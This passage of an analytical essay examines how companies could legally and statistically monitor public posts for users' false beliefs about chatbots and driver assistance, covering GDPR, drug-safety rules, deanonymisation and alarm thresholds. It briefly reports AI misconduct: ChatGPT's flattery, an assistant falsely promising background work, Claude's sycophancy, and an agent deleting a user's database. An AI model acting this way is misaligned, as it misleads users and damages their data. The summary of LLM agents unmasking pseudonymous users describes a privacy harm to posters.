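Posting in public does not count as consent to a company collecting the post. The European Data Protection Board adds that a site's failure to block automated collection isn't consent either, and it doubts that a company could get consent from everyone whose posts it collects. That leaves most companies with "legitimate interest", which has three conditions. The company must have a lawful and specific interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people who posted must not outweigh it.

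A carmaker has a specific, easily defended interest in learning which limits of its steering assistance owners misunderstand. It would find it harder to show that it needs users' posts, because it could survey its customers instead. It might answer that a survey covers only the misunderstandings its designers have thought of, and misses customers' relatives and people who have given up on the product.

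It would still have to collect as little as possible, and how much it needs depends heavily on the site. *Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media for Detecting and Monitoring* cites an estimate that adverse drug events appear in 0.2% of posts on general platforms such as Twitter and 8% of posts in patient forums. Without a search filter, a drug company would gather about 500 posts from Twitter for each relevant one, but only 12 or 13 from a patient forum.

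The third condition depends partly on what users could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's examples, people can expect collection if the site is open to everyone and warns them about it, but not if the site blocks automated collection and forbids this use of their data. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) ruled that Meta could rely on legitimate interest to combine Facebook accounts with data from other websites only if it had told users which interest it was pursuing and processed no more data than was strictly necessary.

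### Health and other sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits companies from processing sensitive data, such as data about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. According to Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on targeting of social media users*, even an inference that someone is likely to vote for a certain party is sensitive data. By the same reasoning, an analyst who labels a post "possible delusion" creates health data, even if the poster never mentioned an illness.

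One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that information users enter on a site or reveal by clicking a "Like" button qualifies only if they explicitly chose beforehand, knowing the facts, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. A person's post on an open forum about their own recovery from a delusion may well qualify.

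But the patient must be the one who chose to make the information public. In the invented post about a father who "can't see much since his eye operation", the child, not the father, disclosed the health problem. The teacher and the mechanic's wife did the same when they described their partners' delusions. Witnesses often see a false belief that the user can't, so the exception doesn't cover some of the posts that a chatbot developer would most want to read.

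The EDPB allows some leeway when a company collects sensitive data by accident, provided the company tried to filter such data out and deletes any it finds. The EDPB bases this leeway on a court ruling about search engines and warns against treating it as a general exemption. A carmaker that comes across the eye operation while looking for posts about lane-keeping might be able to use this argument. A chatbot developer that searches for signs of psychosis could not, because it is looking for health data on purpose.

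Drug companies are in a better position than chatbot developers because the GDPR has an exception for work that other laws require to keep medicines safe. A chatbot developer might instead have to work with a university under national rules for scientific research.

### Informing people and deleting their posts

A company that collects personal data from somewhere other than the person it describes normally has to tell that person. The European Data Protection Board accepts that this can take disproportionate effort, for example when a developer gathers old forum posts by millions of people who can't easily be reached, but not when the posts are recent, come from a closed group of 5,000 people and include full names and email addresses. A company that can't notify people individually must at least publish a notice explaining where it got the data, why it is using it and how to object.

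Telling users that their posts are being collected may change what they write. The EDPB warns that large-scale collection can feel like surveillance and lead people to censor themselves. An owner who learns that the carmaker reads the forum may stop mentioning naps on the motorway, which would make driving look safer in the posts even if no one drove differently.

People can also ask a company to delete their data. A company that has kept no names or usernames doesn't have to identify who wrote each post just to answer such requests, but it has to deal with a request if the poster supplies enough information to find the post.

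American law is much looser. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and California's privacy law exempts information that a business reasonably believes consumers have lawfully made public. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the company hiQ had probably not broken the main anti-hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn later won because hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, so a site's terms can still prohibit collecting public posts even where privacy law allows it.

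### What drug regulators require

Drug companies must monitor some sites. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the industry agree common standards, revised its rules on safety reports in 2025. The EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) put the revised rules into effect in the EU on 18 March 2026 and gave companies until 18 September to adapt.

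A drug company must regularly check the websites and social media pages it runs or controls. Guidance from the ABPI, the British drug industry's association, quotes an older European rule to the same effect. The company doesn't have to search the rest of the internet, but it can't ignore what it happens to find there. Training examples from the ICH (2025) show how this works.

| Where the company finds a suspected side effect | Did it have to look there? | How it handles a case that meets reporting requirements |
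|---|---|---|
| Its own product website, Facebook page or jobs page | Yes, regularly | As a spontaneous report |
| An outside forum that it is studying under a plan | No, but it must document the plan | As a solicited report, with an assessment of whether the drug was the cause |
| Instagram, where an employee notices it by chance | No | As a spontaneous report |
| Comments under a video by an influencer it pays | Its contract must ensure that reports reach it | As a spontaneous report |

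Social listening falls in the second row. Before starting, the company has to write down its objective, its sources, which posts it will collect and from what period, how it will review them, and what it will do with any side effects it finds. Regulators can ask to see this document. The EMA applies the same requirement to studies of whether people feel positive or negative about a product, so a marketing department has to meet it even when it isn't looking for harm.

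The company does not have to search for side effects beyond its planned review, and according to slides from the EMA, the new guidance supports limiting the scope of screening. This addresses a concern that the IMI recorded at the end of the WEB-RADR project. Regulators and companies feared that if every post counted as a spontaneous report, the volume would stifle innovation and make existing systems worse at detecting signals.

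These rules don't cover AI products in general. If they had applied to chatbots in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to check its own developer forum but not Reddit. A user listed the complaints about the flattering model on the forum, and those complaints had reached the top of Reddit. A written plan would still be useful to an AI developer, because it makes it harder to quietly abandon a search when the results are embarrassing.

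### What users expect

Fiesler and Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for a 2018 study. Few knew that researchers might use their public tweets, and most thought that researchers should ask permission first. Their answers also depended on who was doing the research and what it was about. In a 2021 survey, Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton asked American Facebook users to judge hypothetical studies. Users' comfort also varied with the researchers' field, the type of content, the purpose and whether people knew about the data collection.

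Neither survey covered a company reading its own customers' posts. People might accept this more readily if the purpose is to prevent accidents, or less readily because the company could use the same posts to defend itself in court. A developer could find out by describing its actual plan to a sample of users before starting.

Some people don't realise that their words are public. In July 2025 Fast Company reported that thousands of ChatGPT conversations were turning up in Google searches, including some about intimate problems. The users had created a link to share a conversation and ticked a box that let search engines find it. OpenAI quickly removed the option, saying it had given people too many chances to share things by accident. 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations.

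These conversations would be better evidence of miscalibrated trust than almost any forum post, because they contain both the chatbot's answer and the user's reaction. But many of the users probably meant to show a conversation to one friend. They chose to tick the box, but hardly with the full knowledge of the facts that the CJEU's test requires. An analyst who finds such a collection should therefore not use it.

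### Identifying the people behind usernames

Language models have made pseudonyms much weaker protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before giving the agents the material. The agents still named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. In two smaller tests on Reddit, the agents identified 25% to 52% of users.

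These people were easier to identify than most because they had once linked their accounts to their real names. Another test involved people who had not done so, scientists whose interviews Anthropic had partly redacted and then published. The agents tried to identify 33 of them and got nine right and two wrong, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. Lermen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Li identified six of 24.

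Some accounts remain hard to connect. Lermen and colleagues used a different system to match the same people's activity across Reddit's film communities, and it found only 2.8% of the matches when 99% of its answers had to be right. But a carmaker or chatbot company has its own customer records, which these researchers lacked. If a post gives the car's model, the software version and the time of a near miss, the company may be able to find the owner in its logs within minutes.

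### Faces, children and bystanders

Videos record people who never decided to post anything. A clip from the driver's seat may include a passenger's voice, a child in the back, a pedestrian's face and another car's number plate. Under the GDPR, a picture of a face becomes biometric data when someone processes it by technical means that can uniquely identify the person. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before collecting a scan of someone's face, and the EU's AI Act bans building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet.

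A safety analyst needs to record only what the car did, the weather, the type of road and whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and can then delete the footage without identifying anyone. But once the footage is deleted, nobody can check whether a driver who seemed to be asleep was acting.

Children's posts are harder to handle because the EDPB recommends leaving out sites used mainly by minors, and on other sites an analyst often can't tell how old a poster is. But teenagers use chatbots for company and advice, and an analyst who excludes their forums will learn little about what they believe. A developer could study this group with parents' consent, although teenagers may be less frank if their parents know about the study.

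### Getting access to the posts

A website doesn't have to hand over its posts just because the purpose is lawful. Reddit and X sell access through interfaces that answer automated requests. In 2023 Reddit set a price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests. One request can return up to 100 posts, so at that price the 5.7 million posts in the study by Rowe and colleagues would cost only about $14. Permission is a greater obstacle than price, because commercial users need an agreement with Reddit. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had taken users' posts without one.

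X has charged far more. In 2023 it charged $5,000 a month for a plan covering a million posts, or half a cent per post, and it has since been moving developers towards paying for what they use. Its terms forbid automated collection without written permission. Since November 2024, they have also set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views in a day in breach of the terms. X's rules for developers also restrict inferring a user's health or matching an account to a person outside X without consent. Both companies have changed their terms repeatedly, so a developer has to check the current ones before planning a monitor around either site.

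Researchers in Europe have access rights that companies lack. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data. Since October 2025, researchers who pass a stricter vetting process can also request data that isn't public. Getting the data can still be difficult. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

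An AI developer can't use Article 40 for its own monitoring, because researchers must be independent of commercial interests. A university team could apply and publish results that the developer could read, but the research must concern systemic risks connected with the platforms. A study of how videos on X spread dangerous ideas about chatbots might qualify, but a study of whether owners understand their car's steering probably would not. Reddit, the source for most large studies of posts about AI, was not on the Commission's list of very large platforms when the vetting process began.

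### What each safeguard costs in evidence

Paraphrasing a post stops people from finding the original by searching for its words, which is why Rowe and colleagues released summaries of the Reddit posts they studied. The facts in the post remain, though, and may be enough to identify the writer. Removing them can make the post useless. Tesla's engineers could try to reproduce the lake incident only because the owner had given the software version and shown the place. A paraphrase can also turn a joke into a sincere claim, so at least two people should label the original before anyone rewrites it.

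Aggregation replaces individual posts with counts, such as 40 owners who think the car stops for stalled lorries. In separate draft guidelines, the EDPB (2026) gives three tests for whether data are anonymous: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other records or infer something about that person. A table of counts can pass these tests, but researchers can't correct the classifier's errors in it or use it to answer questions that come up later.

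Even counts can expose someone. If a company reports that 12 owners admitted sleeping at the wheel, and that 11 of them live outside Norway, anyone who knows the one Norwegian owner on the forum learns that this person admitted it. A minimum group size prevents this by suppressing any count below, say, ten people. But new problems begin with small counts. Pierce and colleagues found only 13 usable posts about ten drug-safety problems, so a minimum of 20 would have hidden every one. A sensible compromise is to let a few trained reviewers see small groups and apply the minimum to everything that leaves the team.

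Deleting posts after a short time, perhaps 90 days, limits the damage from a leak and respects people who later remove what they wrote. It also makes backtesting impossible, because a better classifier can't be run on deleted posts. The company could keep the date, the product version and a short statement of the belief, which is enough to measure lead time but not to check the original label. It may have to suspend deletion once it expects a lawsuit or a regulator's request.

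A ban on linking posts to customer accounts excludes more useful information than any other safeguard. A link would often show details missing from the post, such as which version the driver had and how often they looked away. It would also let the company build a file on any customer who criticises it in public. If that became known, many people would stop posting, and the monitor would lose far more evidence than the links had provided. The company can get part of the benefit by inviting posters to share their logs, or by checking how common the behaviour is across all its cars without trying to identify the person who described it.

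### Should a company contact someone in danger?

If the post about the father's eyesight is sincere and his car has only Level 2 driver assistance, the carmaker knows better than any other reader that his next trip could kill him or a pedestrian. Sending the poster a message takes little effort, and a company that read the post and did nothing would struggle to explain its silence after a crash. Some people who post about a relative's delusion have no one left to ask and would welcome a reply.

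But most people flagged by software will not be in danger. In the worked example of a classifier with 15% precision, 495 of the 585 flagged posts were false alarms. Contacting all 585 writers would show hundreds of people that the company had been reading their posts and had misunderstood them. The company might also have to identify people to contact them privately. A message can make things worse, since a man who believes ChatGPT has chosen him as a prophet could take an email from OpenAI as proof.

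In 2014, Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched an app that scanned tweets for signs of distress and alerted the writer's followers. It suspended the app within two weeks after complaints about privacy and the risk of abuse. Facebook has scanned its users' posts for signs of suicide risk since 2017, but left out the EU. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that a social network could not, in principle, justify its broad collection of data by the need to save lives.

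A public reply from a clearly labelled company account is usually the better way to correct a mistaken belief about a product. It doesn't identify anyone, and other readers with the same belief will see it too. If a post suggests an immediate risk to life, a reviewer can use the platform's own reporting tool, because the platform may be able to reach the person without revealing their identity to the AI company. Reviewers need to know this before they start reading, because they won't have time to wait for the legal department to write a policy when they find such a post.

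## How an AI developer could turn posts into monitoring

No AI company appears to have published a complete procedure for finding its users' false beliefs in public posts, but most of the parts exist. Drug-safety teams have long investigated signals, and language models can read posts very cheaply. The nine steps below combine the two. The company uses posts only to choose which beliefs to investigate, then measures how common each belief is with a survey, a user test or usage data.

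| Step | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List false beliefs that could cause harm | Safety lead and evaluation team | A dated register |
| 2. Choose sources | Safety lead and privacy lawyer | A written list of sites and search terms |
| 3. Filter and classify posts | Data scientist | Flagged posts, with measured precision and recall |
| 4. Remove duplicates, promotion and machine-written posts | Data scientist | A count of separate authors |
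| 5. Compare with a baseline | Data scientist | An alert, or none |
| 6. Review by hand | Two trained reviewers | A decision to reject, watch or investigate |
| 7. Confirm | User researcher | An estimate of how many users hold the belief |
| 8. Act | Executive in charge of the product | A change that addresses the cause, with a deadline |
| 9. Check whether the belief fades | User researcher | A second estimate |

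The safety lead tracks every open signal and is the only person who can close one. The lead shouldn't report to the head of marketing or the product manager, since the company probably judges both on how many people use the product.

### Writing down the false beliefs

"People overtrust citations" is too vague to search for, because reviewers would disagree about which posts show it and no test could prove it wrong. "The assistant opens every page it cites and checks that the page supports the answer" is specific enough. Each belief in the register also needs a dated statement of what the current version can do. An entry for an invented assistant might look like this:

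| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| False belief | The assistant opens every page it cites and checks that the page supports the answer |
| What version 4.1 does (tested 2 March) | Opens the cited page for 71% of citations with web search on, and for none with it off |
| Possible harm | A user acts on a wrong dose or files an invented court case |
| Counts as evidence | "It gives links, so I don't need to check" |
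| Doesn't count | A complaint about a broken link, or an obvious joke |
| Expires | At the next release, or after 90 days |

The capability statement has to come from tests, not from the company's advertising. The expiry date matters because version 4.2 might open and check every page. The belief would then be true, and the team should stop counting it.

The evaluation team can suggest beliefs for the register by asking, for each known failure, what users would have to believe for it to hurt them. The team can also draw beliefs from advertising claims, taken literally, and from accidents with other companies' products, such as the deletion of Lemkin's database. The register should also include harmful undertrust, such as a belief that a reliable safety warning is usually a false alarm.

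A list of beliefs to look for includes only those somebody has already thought of, so reviewers should also read a few hundred randomly chosen posts each month, including some from satisfied users, without looking for any particular belief.

### Collecting and cleaning the posts

The best sources are places where people describe ordinary use, such as product forums, video comments, app reviews and the company's own support tickets. Rowe and colleagues say their software can process support tickets as well as Reddit posts. The list of sources should stay fixed once counting starts, because adding a busy forum would look like a sudden spread of the belief. The privacy safeguards have to be in place before anyone collects a post.

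The classifier should flag posts that express the belief, whether or not they mention harm, and should not discard posts for being short. For each flagged post, it should record the claim, the product version if the poster gives one, and whether the poster acted on the belief. The data scientist then checks random samples of flagged and unflagged posts by hand, and repeats the check whenever the language model behind the classifier changes.

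Removing duplicates is harder than deleting identical text. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that many people shared screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Software that compares only words can't tell that a screenshot and a retyped quotation show the same conversation. The team should count separate authors and, where it can, separate incidents. The number of copies is still worth recording, because a false claim shared by 50,000 people may convince more people.

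A developer needs to count promotional posts separately, because an influencer who is paid to say that an assistant "checks everything" may not believe it, though their followers might believe it.

Machine-written posts are a growing problem, and they are often hard to identify from the text alone. Account behaviour can help. For example, twenty new accounts that praise the same feature within an hour are suspicious even if their posts sound natural. The team should calculate each week's result with and without suspect accounts, and investigate further if only one result triggers an alert.

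### When a rise should trigger an alarm

Suppose users of the invented assistant write 40,000 posts a week, and 200 of them show the belief that the assistant checks its sources. The classifier finds 80% of these posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The table compares a normal week with one in which twice as many posts show the belief.

| | Normal week | Belief doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that show the belief | 200 | 400 |
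| Correctly flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Wrongly flagged | 796 | 792 |
| Total flagged | 956 | 1,112 |

The number of posts that show the belief has doubled, but the number of flagged posts has risen by only 16%, because most flagged posts are false alarms in both weeks. Whether 156 extra posts are cause for concern depends on how much the total normally varies.

The simplest assumption is that counts follow a Poisson process, in which posts arrive independently and at a steady average rate. The variance then equals the mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of 956, or about 31:

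$$\frac{1{,}112 - 956}{\sqrt{956}} \approx 5.0$$

Posts don't arrive independently, because people reply to one another, copy jokes and react to the same news. If this makes the variance nine times larger than it would be for independent posts, the standard deviation is three times larger, at about 93. A rise of five standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance, then becomes a rise of only 1.7, which an ordinary busy week could produce.

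A team that wrongly assumed a Poisson process might set the alarm at three standard deviations above normal, or 1,049 flagged posts. Because the actual variance is larger than the team assumed, about one normal week in six would exceed that threshold. If the team tracked 30 beliefs, it would get roughly 250 false alerts a year instead of the two it expected, and reviewers would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

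Raising the threshold to three of the larger standard deviations, or about 1,235 posts, fixes the false alerts but makes the monitor nearly useless. If the number of posts showing the belief doubled, the total would pass the threshold in only about one week in nine. That number would have to nearly triple before the total passed the threshold in an average week.

Better classification helps more than any choice of threshold. If a second model reread the flagged posts and cut the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.5% without losing true positives, the total would normally be 359 and would rise to 518 if the true positives doubled. That rise is 2.8 standard deviations, even if the variance is nine times that of a Poisson process. Human readers could do better still if they read every flagged post and made no mistakes. The count would then rise from 160 to 320, or 4.2 standard deviations under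 the same assumption about variance.

Human review is the main cost. At the price per post that Rowe and colleagues paid, a model could process the week's 40,000 posts for about $25. Reading 956 flagged posts at one a minute would take a person 16 hours, and covering 30 beliefs with similar totals would take about 13 full-time reviewers. Reading a random sample of 200 flagged posts for each belief would take only about three. In the example, the number of correct flags in the sample would rise from about 33 to 58. That is well outside sampling error, but the share of correct flags also varies from week to week for other reasons.

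The team can estimate the variance of its weekly totals from about a year of data. It should also track the share of posts flagged, because a product launch that increased all posting by half would raise the total to 1,434 even if people's beliefs hadn't changed. Comparing the product with its rivals, as disproportionality analysis does in drug safety, would miss a belief that people hold about all the products.

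Developers shouldn't wait for a statistical alarm before reviewing reports of rare, severe dangers. If one credible poster describes acting on a belief that could kill someone, the post should go to a reviewer the same day.

### From an alert to a confirmed belief

Reviewers who know that an alert has gone off may see the belief in posts that don't express it. To prevent this, the data scientist can mix posts from the alert week with posts from earlier weeks and hide the dates. Two reviewers then label each post independently. Afterwards they look at the dates and check for a news story, a popular joke or a new version that could explain the rise.

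If the signal remains, the user researcher surveys a random sample of users, including people who never post. Suppose 240 of 600 respondents say the assistant always reads the pages it links to. That is 40%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The survey should also ask about a feature that doesn't exist. If 12% say the assistant has it, some of the 40% are probably guessing too.

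A user test shows whether people rely on the belief. The researcher could give 100 people an answer with one citation that doesn't support it, ask them to use the answer in a short report, and record how many open the link. Aggregated logs show how often users as a whole open links, but those who don't may have checked the fact elsewhere or may not care whether it is true. The survey is closest to measuring $e$, the expected success rate, while the test and the logs measure reliance.

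### Matching the response to the cause

The same false belief can have different causes, so the company needs to know why people hold it before choosing a response.

| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The screen suggests a check that didn't happen | Test users point to the link as proof | A warning beside the link, such as "page not opened" |
| A single mistake can do serious damage | Posts about deletions or payments nobody approved | A safer default, such as a backup or limited access |
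| The company's claims exceed its test results | Users quote an advertisement or an executive | A correction as prominent as the claim |
| Nobody has measured the failure | The register has no test result | A new evaluation |
| The next version will be worse at something users already trust | Tests before release | A delayed release |

Warnings are easy to add but often the weakest option, because people learn to work around them, as the drivers in the month-long Tesla study did. A safer default, such as Replit's separate databases, doesn't depend on users reading a warning. For agents, Rowe and colleagues suggest logs of every action, a confirmation step before important ones and a way to undo them.

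Sometimes the assistant itself creates the false belief. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who waited for hours because ChatGPT repeatedly told them it would work in the background and gave delivery times. It later said it couldn't do the work. In such a case, the developer would do better to retrain the model and add an evaluation for false claims about its abilities than to put a small notice at the bottom of the screen while the assistant keeps making the same promise.

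Delaying a release is the most expensive response, and commercial pressure against it will be strongest. After its April 2025 update made its model flatter users, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when tests showed that users liked the model. It also promised to explain known limitations when it announced smaller updates. If specific enough, those explanations would be a public version of the register's capability statements.

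### Checking that the belief fades

A company can learn most about a change by giving it to some users first. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen users see the new label beside links and another 1,000 don't. A month later, 24% of the first group and 39% of the second think the assistant always reads its sources. The difference of 15 percentage points, give or take four, is good evidence that the label works. But about a quarter of the users who saw the label still hold the belief, so the company may need to improve the product as well.

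The safety lead can close a signal if the belief is rarer in a survey than a limit set in advance, or if a new version passes tests that show the belief is now true. After a change to the interface or marketing, the belief should stay below the limit in two surveys at least three months apart. The company reopens the signal if a later release makes the belief false again or more dangerous.

A fall in posts isn't enough to justify closing a signal, for the same reasons that the fall in phantom-braking complaints was hard to interpret. People may stop posting about a belief they still hold.

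### An honest test of the monitor

A company should test the monitor on past cases before relying on it. The team first freezes the classifier, the list of beliefs, the sources and the alarm threshold. It then runs the monitor week by week on old posts, stopping when the company or public first recognised each problem. The team also matches each case with several non-cases, such as releases of similar products that attracted similar numbers of posts and news stories but involved no known false belief.

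Hindsight can bias this test. A language model trained in 2026 was probably trained on text about the flattering version of GPT-4o, so it may flag posts from April 2025 because of that later coverage. The people who write the list of beliefs also know what happened. The team could use an older model and have someone write the list from documents that predate each case. A slower test, but one less prone to hindsight, is to run the frozen monitor for the next year, seal its alerts with an outside auditor and compare them with what happens.

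Suppose the team tests 20 cases and 60 non-cases. The monitor raises an alert before the recognition date in nine of the cases and raises a false alert in six of the non-cases. Nine of its 15 alerts are correct, so its precision is 60%. But the team chose to include one case for every three non-cases, and real problems are probably much rarer. If there were one case for every 100 non-cases, the monitor would raise about 22 false alerts for every true one, and its precision would be about 4%.

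Lead time can mislead in a similar way. If the nine successful alerts came a median of five weeks early, a company might advertise "five weeks' warning". But the median for all 20 cases is zero if the 11 missed cases count as no warning. The team should publish the lead time for every case, the missed cases, the precision at a realistic ratio and the hours reviewers spent on false alerts.

The developer should also compare the monitor with an employee who spends an hour each morning reading the main forums and support tickets. Ordinary reading was enough to find the first Autopilot videos and the complaints about ChatGPT's flattery. The monitor is worth running only if it finds problems that this employee would miss or find later.

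### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now

The companies' published work mostly concerns private conversations. At OpenAI, Sheahan used reasoning models to find chats in which the user's mood worsened and to assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. The study used only conversations that users' settings allowed. Chats in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan also used the models to group the problems, which revealed known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. These differences matched feedback on social media, so public posts served as a check on the analysis of private chats.

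Sheahan measured precision and recall on a test set with a higher share of problem conversations than normal ChatGPT use. More capable models did better, mainly because they missed fewer problems. As in the invented backtest, precision on such a set will be higher than in ordinary use, where most conversations are fine.

For finding overtrust, the bigger weakness is that the method starts by searching for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. A user who is delighted with a wrong answer shows no such change, so the search would not select that conversation. The models detected some problems that users seemed to have missed, but only in conversations the search had already selected.

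Anthropic's 2026 analysis *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures measure Claude's behaviour rather than users' beliefs, but they show which topics are most likely to lead Claude to agree with a false belief. Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, came closer to measuring users' beliefs.

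In Google's Reddit study, Rowe and colleagues propose that product safety teams run the software continuously on forums about their own products, look for harms missing from the company's list of risks, and focus testing on the fastest-growing categories. They present this as something teams could do, not as Google's current practice. They also suggest an interactive tool for product teams as future work.

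None of these published methods includes the central step of the procedure above, which is comparing a specific belief with a dated test of the version the user had. The companies may make this comparison privately.

### Incident databases depend on the news

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases from many companies, but mostly after a reporter has written about them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to catalogue incidents from news outlets. Rowe and colleagues report that it holds more than 17,000 incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has over 1,600 reports that volunteers and others submitted from news, industry and academic sources.

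One entry in the OECD's monitor, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving System Fails to Stop at Red Lights*, describes owners who shared videos and accounts of their cars running red lights. Software wrote the summary and classed the events as an incident. The owners' posts reached the database through news articles, so it would miss a post that no journalist noticed.

The monitor also sorts events by harm. The OECD's *Tesla FSD AI Misclassifies Horse-Drawn Carriage as Truck During Test Drive* describes a widely shared video in which the car's display repeatedly shows a carriage as a truck or van. The monitor classed this as a hazard because the article reported no injury or accident. That category is useful for near misses, but it would miss a driver who wrongly believes that the car recognises carriages and has never encountered one, because no event has occurred.

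A developer can still use these databases to find mistakes that its own users might make next. They are less suitable for measuring lead time, because the first news article may appear long after the company learned of the problem.

### What European law requires, and when

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Under the current wording, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from "other sources" besides the organisations that use it. Public posts could be one such source, but Article 72 doesn't mention them.

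Providers must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, so posts that show overtrust could be relevant evidence.

Article 72 of the AI Act covers neither driver assistance nor most ordinary use of chatbots. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those intended for hiring, education or access to essential services. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because somebody asks it for legal advice. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval laws, and Article 72 isn't among the few articles of the Act that apply to them.

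In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of the Act's requirements through a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act begins to apply generally |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
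| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The guidance replaces a compulsory template that the Commission should have adopted by February 2026. Providers of the first group of systems will have only three months between the guidance deadline and the start of the requirements. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

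The start date of Article 72 is less clear. The postponement applies to three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly treats monitoring and incident reporting as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the requirements that a provider would have to check don't apply to those products until 2028, so it is hard to see what monitoring could achieve before then.

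Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and within ten days if somebody has died. Reviewers need to know these deadlines because reading a post about a death could start the reporting period. The Commission had not published its final guidance on these reports when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared.

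The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, comes closer to recommending social listening. Its examples of monitoring after release include collecting users' feedback and watching "public forums, and/or social media for patterns of use". The code is voluntary and deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. A belief that an assistant reads its sources would probably not qualify by itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties.

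The code also warns that information about the lead-up to a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of the incident. That is a good reason to keep dated records of beliefs, test results and rejected alerts, as far as privacy law allows.

### Rivals, fans and false posts

Anyone who knows that a company acts on posts has a reason to fake them. In the worked example, a rival would need only about 350 convincing posts in a week to push the total from 956 past the higher threshold of 1,235. A language model could write them in minutes. Counting authors instead of posts and giving less weight to new accounts would make the attack harder but not impossible.

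Fans can distort the count in the other direction by burying a worried owner's post under replies that blame the owner, or by persuading moderators to remove it. Tesla's agreement with early FSD testers encouraged them to post selectively. Suppression is harder to detect than a flood of fake posts because the evidence is missing. One warning sign is a problem that disappears from a forum while support tickets about it continue.

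The survey in step 7 is the best protection against fake posts. A rival who invents 350 owners on Reddit can't easily get them into a random sample of the company's customers. Because posts can be faked, no number of them should automatically trigger a change to the product. The company should also keep its exact thresholds confidential, though an outside auditor needs to see them.

Staff can manipulate the count too. If a manager's bonus depends on reducing the number of posts about a false belief, deleting threads from the company's own forum is easier than correcting the belief. Surveys run by an outside organization are a safer basis for bonuses.

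### When the company helped create the belief

A company that monitors both overtrust and undertrust has more reason to correct undertrust, because undertrust loses customers straight away, while overtrust can increase sales until something goes wrong. This conflict between sales and safety is worst when the company's own marketing caused the overtrust, because the safety lead then has to tell colleagues that a successful campaign is dangerous. A regulator may also demand the findings, as NHTSA did in July 2026 with Tesla's research on customers' understanding.

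Even when no one hides anything, a company can also deceive itself into a wrong decision by measuring what pleases customers. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* argues that the training behind ChatGPT's April 2025 update rewarded the model for pleasing people immediately instead of helping them.

An outside monitor, such as a university, a consumer organisation or a regulator, has no sales to protect and can compare several companies' products. It can also say publicly that an advertisement is misleading. But outsiders usually can't survey a random sample of customers or see usage logs, and they often don't know how reliable each version of a product is. They also have their own interests, since alarming findings attract publicity and funding.

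The code of practice could help with the missing test results. Companies that sign it agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules. The companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This access is for studying systemic risks, so a company would have to extend it voluntarily to cover everyday misunderstandings.

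I think outsiders should collect the posts, keep the public list of suspected false beliefs and commission the surveys. The company would invite a random sample of its customers to take part in the surveys, supply dated test results for each version and answer each confirmed finding within a fixed time. If it disputed a finding, it would have to publish the test or survey that supported its view.
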